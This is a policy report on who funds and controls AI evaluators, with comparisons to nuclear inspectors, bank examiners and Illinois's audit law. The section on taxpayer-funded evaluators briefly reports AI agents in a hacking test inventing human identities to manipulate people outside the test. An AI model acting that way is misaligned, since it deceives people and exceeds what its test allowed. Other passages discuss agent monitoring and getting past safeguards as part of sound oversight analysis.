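The Gujarat method depended on a second team that could measure the same physical quantity cheaply and soon after the first. Some AI evaluations can be checked in nearly the same way. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 30% of 200 hacking tasks, and a second team finds that it solved 45% of another 200 drawn from the same pool. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about ten points only 5% of the time, so a 15-point gap would need an explanation. Repeating a random fifth of such tests would probably cost little compared with designing them.

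The second team would need access to the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same computing budget per task. This could be hard to confirm, because developers often change their systems after a test. Brundage and colleagues describe an early project, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. Such a tool could help the second team confirm that it was testing the same model.

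Logs are also suitable. If an evaluator says that a company's monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted violations by its AI agents, someone else can count the alarms in the same records, provided the records are complete.

Repeating a test catches invented or careless results, but it can't show that the test was too easy. In Gujarat, the rules specified which pollutants to measure, and auditors and college teams used standard procedures. But a lenient evaluator who designs an AI test can choose tasks that make a dangerous model look harmless, and a second team that runs the same tasks will get the same score. To detect this, the second team would have to design its own test, which is slower and more expensive, and any disagreement might then come from differences between the tests rather than from dishonesty.

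Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder still, because there is no agreed limit and no measuring instrument. Honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's protections would stop a skilled attacker. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators had done little work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat, and that companies' claims about them were often too vague to verify. Evaluators can measure part of this, for example by timing how long a new team takes to get past a safeguard, but someone must still decide whether, say, 40 hours is long enough.

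An accuracy bonus could even do harm here. The funder would have no true value to compare reports against, so it would have to reward evaluators for agreeing with one another, and an evaluator who noticed something the others missed would lose money by reporting it.

A second team is unlikely to expose leniency in judgements like these, so independence depends much more on who chooses the evaluator and who can dismiss them. Random assignment would be harder to organise than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the trial's first year. AI has only a handful of specialist evaluators, and an embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. A fund for AI evaluation could also assign evaluators for a fixed term of more than a year, which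 the developer could not cut short.

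## Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners: levies that fund staff inside firms

Inspectors at American nuclear plants already have the kind of long, protected assignment that a fund for AI evaluation could offer. They work at one plant for years, the owner cannot choose or dismiss them, and industry fees cover most of the cost. National banks also pay for the government examiners who work in their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded AI evaluators to bank supervisors. Even with these arrangements, nuclear inspectors have missed serious dangers, and bank regulators have tolerated serious dangers they knew about.

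### How nuclear plants pay for inspection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Congress sets its budget each year, and the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of that money from the firms it regulates, excluding the cost of certain activities such as general homeland security work. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5 million and the exclusions at $152.6 million. That left the industry to pay about $818.8 million, or 84% of the budget.

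Some of this comes from hourly fees. The NRC charges each firm for the time its staff spend on that firm's licences and inspections, at a rate that rose from $318 to $337 in August 2026. It divides the rest among licence holders as annual fees:

annual fees = budget − excluded activities − hourly fees

For 2026, this is $971.5 million − $152.6 million − $188.2 million, or about $631 million. Each operating reactor owes $5.88 million of that, including a charge for overseeing spent fuel.

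Under this formula, the NRC's revenue does not depend on how much it inspects or whether it annoys an operator. If the NRC plans 100 extra hours of inspection at one plant, that plant's bill rises by $33,700 and the total the NRC must raise through annual fees falls by the same amount. The plant's owner still has a financial reason to want fewer hours.

Owners are getting fewer inspection hours because of a political decision. In March 2026, the NRC approved a lighter inspection programme, with a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the decision, describes a shift in the agency's resources "from oversight to licensing". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, estimates in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that this and earlier reforms cut direct inspection hours by about 40%,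 to a little over 1,200 a year. If that figure is for one plant, the owner saves roughly 800 hours a year, worth $270,000 at the current rate. But unless Congress also cuts the NRC's budget, the agency will have to recover the difference through annual fees.

The NRC also needs Congress to release its money each year, even though most of it comes from industry. Resident inspectors are supposed to keep working during a government shutdown, but the agency still missed its 2025 target for completing routine inspections, which *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes to the shutdown late that year. Alaska's levy has the same weakness.

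### Living near the plant

The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tried stationing inspectors at plants in 1974. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. There are now about 150. The NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program* describes how they visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to workers who have safety concerns. They report significant problems to the operator and to their own managers, and the NRC decides whether to take enforcement action.

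The plant has to provide an office for its resident inspectors. Federal rules reproduced by FindLaw suggest 250 square feet, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supplies the furniture and communications equipment. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) normally calls for two resident inspectors at a site with one or two reactors. It also calls for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the plant can't easily predict. This should reduce the observer effect a little, but the minimum covers less than 1% of the around 5,600 night and weekend hours in a year.

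Residents usually live in the community around the plant, and after several years they may find it hard to be tough on people they know. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and it limits how long they can stay at one site. The limit used to be five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) said this seemed to have helped keep residents objective. It later became seven, and in September 2025 the commission raised it to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). Commissioner Hanson had argued that forcing inspectors to move every seven years made it difficult to recruit and keep them (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025).

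If all 150 resident inspectors stayed until the limit, about 21 would have to move each year under the old rule and 15 under the new one. The new rule gives the NRC more experienced inspectors and fewer vacancies, but weaker protection against inspectors growing too close to the plants they inspect. Nobody knows how much weaker that protection is, and the commission asked its staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention but not on objectivity.

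A cheaper safeguard is to send resident inspectors elsewhere for short periods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2026) inspection manual for nuclear fuel facilities requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This lets them compare it with their own site without moving house.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside.

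Resident inspectors had worked at Davis-Besse throughout the years the acid was doing this damage. They knew about some of the symptoms, such as rust and boric acid that kept clogging filters inside the containment building, but did not trace them to the lid. Nobody could examine the lid closely while the reactor was running. The operator, FirstEnergy, had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected and cleaned the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements.

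The resident inspectors did not depend on FirstEnergy for their jobs, so the funding model does little to explain what they missed. They could not clearly see the damaged part and relied on the operator's account of it.

Managers at the NRC made a separate mistake when they let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The staff, worried about cracked nozzles at similar reactors, had drafted an order in late 2001 to shut it down by the end of that year. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The agency's own income was not at stake, so regulators can evidently be lenient without any financial reward.

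Residents could still miss a slow accumulation of small signs. The current manual says that inspections cover only small samples of a plant's activities, which inspectors choose by risk. It also tells inspectors to leave the tracking of minor findings to the plant's own system for correcting problems. Inspectors review trends in that system twice a year, and a visiting team examines it more thoroughly. However, the March 2026 decision made the team visits less frequent, cut two people from the team and narrowed the scope of its work.

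### How banks pay for their examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. It receives no annual appropriation from Congress. Banks pay it an assessment twice a year. Larger banks pay more, but a bank with twice the assets pays less than twice as much. Banks in poor condition also pay a surcharge. The OCC keeps teams of examiners on site all year at the largest banks, which cannot choose these examiners or refuse to pay for them.

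This funding protects the OCC from government shutdowns better than the NRC's funding protects the NRC. But the OCC collects assessments only from banks with national charters, so a bank can stop paying it by switching to a different charter. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* (2009) that fear of losing fees had made both the OCC and a second Treasury agency reluctant to act against banks.

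That second agency was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw thrifts, banks that lend mainly for housing. It too charged fees twice a year, based on each thrift's size, condition and complexity. Its largest payer was Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Washington Mutual paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. If Washington Mutual had left, the OTS would have had to raise other thrifts' fees by 14% to 18% to replace the money, before any savings from no longer examining it.

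### What the examiners found at Washington Mutual

The examiners did much of their job well. Between 2004 and 2008, they identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. These included weak lending standards, high error rates and poor appraisals. Year after year, the examiners told the board to fix the problems, but the agency did not discuss enforcement action internally until 2008 and kept rating the bank "fundamentally sound" until February of that year. The bank failed that September, the largest bank failure in American history.

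Superiors sometimes overruled the examiners. In 2007, an OTS policy official objected to loans to borrowers who gave no information about their income or assets. The agency's western office replied that his views might not represent its policy. When federal regulators issued tighter guidance on risky mortgages, Washington Mutual calculated that following it would cut the volume of one of its main products by a third, and the OTS gave the bank extra time to comply.

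The agency's director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email. He later testified that the word was a habit from his time working in Congress. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, suggested that the bank's fees may have been part of the reason the agency did not act (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). The subcommittee's report gave more weight to a culture of deference, weak standards and the bank's profits, but said conflicts of interest may also have played a part.

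Some evidence suggests that the fees were not the only cause. Two of the bank's former risk officers, who had also dealt with the OCC, said the OTS was much softer, even though bank fees also funded the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the bank's backup supervisor, had a strong reason to be strict, because its insurance fund held about $45 billion and might have had to cover losses on the bank's $188 billion in deposits. Yet before 2008 the FDIC also accepted the favourable rating, because the risky loans had not yet caused losses.

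A second monitor is much less useful if the first controls its access to the firm. From 2006, the OTS denied data to the FDIC's examiner at the bank, kept him out of an examination and refused for several months to give him space on site. In 2008, the FDIC pressed for a lower rating but took no enforcement action itself. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* recounts that a senior FDIC official told investigators enforcement action would have been seen as an "act of war".

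Secrecy made it easier for the OTS to stay lenient. Supervisors don't normally publish their ratings or examination findings, so outsiders could not compare the 500 deficiencies with the agency's lack of action. This kept the chance of exposure (q in the earlier model of leniency) low until the bank collapsed. Publishing everything might have started a bank run, but the OTS could have sent unresolved findings to the FDIC automatically.

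### Countrywide changes regulator

Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, legally replaced its regulators by changing its bank's charter. The bank had a national charter, so the OCC supervised it and the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company. Converting to a thrift charter put both under the OTS, which approved the change in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007).

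National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* reported that Countrywide said it would be better placed to grow as a thrift with one main regulator. That may have been true, since dealing with two regulators is expensive. But the Office of Thrift Supervision also had a reputation for flexibility, and it gained a very large new fee payer. Other thrifts and the agencies that stood to lose their fees could see that switching was practical.

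In the leniency model, the regulator takes the place of the monitor. If enforcement had made Washington Mutual ten percentage points more likely to leave, the OTS would have faced an expected loss of $3 million a year. This figure is illustrative, and the agency's managers may never have made such a calculation. They could have been lenient simply because they were used to seeing thrifts as clients.

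Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and gave the OCC responsibility for federal thrifts. Banks can no longer switch to the OTS as Countrywide did, but a national bank can still convert to a state charter and pay fees to a state supervisor.

### Which features of a levy matter most

Constellation, the biggest American nuclear operator, is the largest payer of fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It runs 21 reactors at an annual fee of $5.88 million each, for a total of $123 million, or 15% of the NRC's fee income. Washington Mutual supplied about the same share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's fee income. But Constellation cannot switch to another nuclear regulator, and if it closed a reactor, the NRC would spread the lost fee over the remaining payers.

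A large payer is therefore most dangerous when it can take its money elsewhere. It may still have more political influence than a small one, so spreading the cost widely is still worthwhile. A levy on frontier AI developers alone could not spread it far. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply 20% of the monitor's funding, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied. It would be important to prevent any of them from reducing its bill by moving its headquarters or choosing a different licensing body.

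If taxpayers paid half, the share supplied by each of the five developers would fall to 10%. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend this mix of public and developer money for AI after comparing nine audit regimes in other industries. They found that public bodies were more involved in auditing where a few firms dominated the market, though they did not measure whether the audits worked better.

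Rotation can protect the judgement of people on site, but it does little to protect that of their superiors. The OTS replaced its lead examiner at Washington Mutual during the years of inaction, and the new one met the same resistance from the regional office. Rotating embedded evaluators would also be harder than rotating nuclear inspectors, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator who moved every three years would soon know the secrets of several direct competitors, and each developer could reasonably ask to keep that person out.

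## Who pays AI evaluators in 2026: Accenture, METR and public institutes

Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors comes from his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As one step, he wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He said Anthropic would do this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

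The pledge covered access and duties but not payment. Anthropic has since brought in Accenture and METR as evaluators. It pays Accenture directly, but METR takes no money from Anthropic.

### Accenture, a paid evaluator

Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, within days of the essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its evaluators will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) and test the safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees directly.

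*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic is contracting directly with its monitor, as large vessels off Alaska do, but without the Alaskan system's protections for the data. No public agency trains Accenture's evaluators, sets their methods or receives their findings. Anthropic also volunteered for this monitoring and could presumably end it.

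Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". That could mean recruitment, training, software or computing power as well as fees, so the figure is not the price of a contract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, added the two sums together in its headline and described the investment as a commitment, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

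Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion in revenue that Accenture reported for its 2025 financial year. Accenture could afford to lose the work, though Faculty's managers would feel the loss much more. Investors seem to have expected more from the partnership than fees. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which added more than $1 billion to the company's market value.

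Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced in December 2025, tens of thousands of Accenture's developers get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The companies also sell a joint service that helps other firms' software teams adopt AI, and they are developing products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture has since become the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc.

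Accenture therefore earns money by persuading its clients to use Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt its sales. In the earlier model of leniency, these sales belong in V, the value of future work that an honest report puts at risk. Some sales would be at risk even if Anthropic welcomed the report, because the clients might read it too.

US securities rules do not treat an accountant as independent if it has a direct business relationship with the company it audits, other than as an ordinary customer. A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Claude and selling it.

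Accenture's size gives it some bargaining power, since Anthropic would not want to fall out with its largest Claude Code customer. TechInformed reported that Accenture had also announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. Having both deals makes Accenture less dependent on either developer, but it also means that Accenture's evaluators see Anthropic's unreleased models while the firm is a business partner of Anthropic's main rival. Accenture would have to keep its evaluators well apart from its consultants.

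### METR, an evaluator that takes no fee

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models.

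METR does accept free tokens, the units of text that developers charge customers for, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but if a developer stopped supplying them, it would have to find the money to replace them. A larger budget would let METR buy tokens for released models at the public price, but not access to unreleased models, where an embedded evaluator is most useful.

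In October, Anthropic published criteria that require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's financial independence is questionable because of its joint sales with Anthropic, as is METR's operational independence, because it needs Anthropic's tokens, systems and permission to do the work.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and a place to work. They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

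Philanthropy has so far paid for much less capacity than Anthropic and Accenture plan to build. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, a fortieth of the $200 million a year in the calculation above. In Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, someone at METR describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

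A shortage of qualified people may be a tighter limit than money. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and placing a team of six at each of five frontier developers would take 30. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $15 million. Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan would cover that 13 times over, and a few large foundations could probably cover it too. It would be harder to find 30 people who understand frontier models well enough and have no stake in a developer.

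### What METR may publish

METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. It held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

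Few outsiders can check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors develop AI faster.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, which limits the damage from redactions. It used both rights, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to share its main conclusions about risk. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

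These terms protect readers against hidden redactions but don't let them judge the evidence. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might have reached a different estimate. A lenient reading of that material would probably go undiscovered, so q, the chance of exposure in the leniency model, is low.

The fisheries agency receives observers' full records and decides what to keep secret. An AI evaluator could likewise send its unredacted report to a public body, whose staff could check the reasoning without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

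There is some evidence that METR has not lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later and then expanded it.

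METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they could plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

In the leniency model, this suggests that p, the extra chance of losing the client after a bad report, is low for criticism of this kind. It is weaker evidence about p for a finding that would delay a valuable release. Anthropic gains credibility by hosting an evaluator that sometimes disagrees with it, and a dispute over a survey does it little harm compared with a delay of several months.

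### Evaluators funded by taxpayers

The UK AI Security Institute uses public money to employ its own evaluators and to help fund METR, which is outside government. METR therefore gets some money from a source that is neither a developer nor a private donor, but an evaluator with public funding may also hesitate to criticise the government.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before their release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, within two years of founding it. METR belongs to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST created around the institute.

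Neither institute needs a developer's money to pay its staff, so developers lack the most direct way to pressure it. But public funding alone does not give an institute the right to enter a company's offices, and a developer that grants access by agreement can let the agreement lapse. The renaming of the American institute also shows how quickly a new government can change a public evaluator's priorities. An evaluator with several kinds of funder would be less exposed to such a change.

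Public evaluators need outside scrutiny too. The British institute caused an incident of its own while testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how the agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people outside the test. The institute published an account of its own mistake, but its independence from the developers would not have stopped it from playing the incident down if it had wanted to.

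### What other developers have promised

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than Amodei's, which called for continuous access from inside the company. A developer could apparently keep the accord's pledge by choosing an outside firm, paying it and letting it test models remotely.

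OpenAI has gone further by promising to host evaluators in its offices. METR had already tested the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal AI agents, much as it had done at Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have joined METR in pilot risk assessments, but the pilots do not oblige them to continue.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale also matters for evaluation, because bad news costs a company most when it is about to price its shares, and Anthropic will still control its evaluators' access then.

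Amodei (2026) later went beyond voluntary promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Such a law would make it much harder for a developer to remove an evaluator after a critical report, but legislators would still have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluator.

Anthropic is adding evaluators. It works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. Having more evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to silence criticism by dismissing one, but it could also compare them and keep the ones it found easiest to work with.

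### Donors, shares and friends

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still have close social ties to the developer's staff. Gyges considers METR's social ties to Anthropic the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant could not audit a company after living with or dating the people under audit. Anthropic's thousands of employees would also far outnumber METR's staff, which Gyges puts at about 35.

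The argument about donors centres on Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its link to Coefficient Giving, but says METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

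Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. The best public record on this is Anthropic's own announcement of its first funding round, from May 2021. It named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other participants. All three have links to METR's funding:

| Investor in 2021 | Link to METR |
|---|---|
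| Jaan Tallinn | Main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations |
| Eric Schmidt | Co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, which METR lists as a donor |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder of Coefficient Giving, with his wife, Cari Tuna; the link to METR runs through the RAND programme |

The first two links are more direct than the one Gyges describes because METR itself names the funders. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover investors.

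An investor list from 2021 can't show who holds shares in 2026, or how many. Anthropic is still private, so outsiders have no complete register of its owners. When it sells shares to the public, its prospectus will have to name anyone who owns more than 5%, but it could leave out smaller stakes worth billions of dollars.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer removes most of the personal gain, but a charity that owns Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises. If a donor or a donor's charity held $500 million of shares and a critical report cut their value by 1%, the loss would be $5 million, as much as METR wanted for a year's work in one area. A donor who cared only about money would rather not fund such a report.

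The donors presumably care about more than their holdings, since they have chosen to fund people who look for bad news about AI. A donor also cannot withdraw an evaluator's access to Anthropic, and METR has enough supporters that it could probably survive losing one. Donors' holdings therefore seem a weaker source of pressure than Accenture's joint sales. Those holdings could still influence which projects donors fund, and outsiders would not see the projects that went unfunded.

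Bak-Coleman finds the same people moving between developers, charities and evaluators across the field. The head of Guidelight, an evaluation organisation, previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell were being evaluated and a charity with oil money had set up the evaluators. The argument is about structure and public trust, and does not depend on anyone having softened a finding.

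Some movement of staff between these organisations is hard to avoid because the field is young and most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. An evaluator without such people would struggle to notice when a company had set up its tests badly. A rule against hiring former employees of developers would therefore weaken evaluators more than a rule against owning shares in them, since staff can sell shares.

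### The evaluators' replies

METR acknowledges that it has conflicts of interest. Under its policy, staff write down any conflict in detail and consider whether an outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. METR then reduces the conflict where it can and discloses what remains. METR itself judges how an outsider would react, which is a weakness when many of the people judging share the same friends. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and answer part of the criticism.

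METR has also said in the past that it did not mean to claim to audit developers or provide meaningful oversight of them. On that view, some of the criticism applies to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors rather than to METR. METR has access, expertise and the right to publish, but it lacks a supervisor's legal powers.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a different defence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. Readers could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

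Publishing evidence would raise q for Accenture as much as for METR. Cotra acknowledges that redactions and limited staff time make this harder, and that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Six weeks after her essay appeared, Anthropic's redactions showed how large an obstacle redaction can be. Publication is a good defence when a developer is willing to release the evidence, but it may not be willing to release the evidence that matters most.

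In its open letter on embedded evaluation, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, asks developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent" and whose funding would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic could meet the funding condition while still paying Accenture if it fixed the fees for several years and gave up the right to cancel them because of a finding. An expectation of investing $1 billion does not commit Anthropic to either.

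Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's members call themselves independent while depending on donors close to the industry. The members would also benefit from wider demand for embedded evaluators. That is a reason for someone else to set the standard for independence, but the letter's funding conditions are sensible whoever proposed them, and they would apply to the forum's own members as well as consulting firms.

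### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with secure funding still depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

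The two sides also disagree about what part METR played. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how confidential material reaches an outsider, but enforcing those controls can still frighten people who have broken no rule. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

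METR takes no money from OpenAI, so funding METR differently would not have changed this. The financial pressure falls on OpenAI's employees. An employee who would lose $1 million in pay and shares if dismissed, and who sees a 5% chance of dismissal for speaking too freely to an evaluator, faces an expected loss of $50,000 and gains nothing financially by talking.

Resident nuclear inspectors also rely on workers who bring them safety concerns, and federal law protects those workers from retaliation. A developer that hosts evaluators could offer similar protection by contract. It could specify which subjects employees may discuss and which documents they may share, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Evaluators could also routinely interview a random sample of staff, so that talking to METR would no longer mark an employee as a critic.

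## Laws that make AI developers hire their own auditors: Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to host evaluators, and either company could stop. Illinois has become the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally. Both keep direct contracting, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but add rules meant to make it safer. These cover pay, conflicts of interest and, in the federal bill, licences.

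### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

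From the same date, each company must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that later passes the threshold has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and safety reporting, and assesses its internal controls. The company must show the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, but it can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict their notes.

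The company may pay the auditor, but the results can't affect whether or how much it pays. The company also can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but joint sales like Accenture's with Anthropic might not. The ban also doesn't cover an auditor's donors, who could own any amount of the developer's stock.

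The auditor's report goes to the company first. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and keeps the full version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

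If officials obtain an unredacted report, the Act exempts it from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected this to happen occasionally. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but the evidence needed to justify the lawsuit might be in the redacted passages.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A company that promises little can pass easily. For example, one existing framework says the developer "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find the developer had violated.

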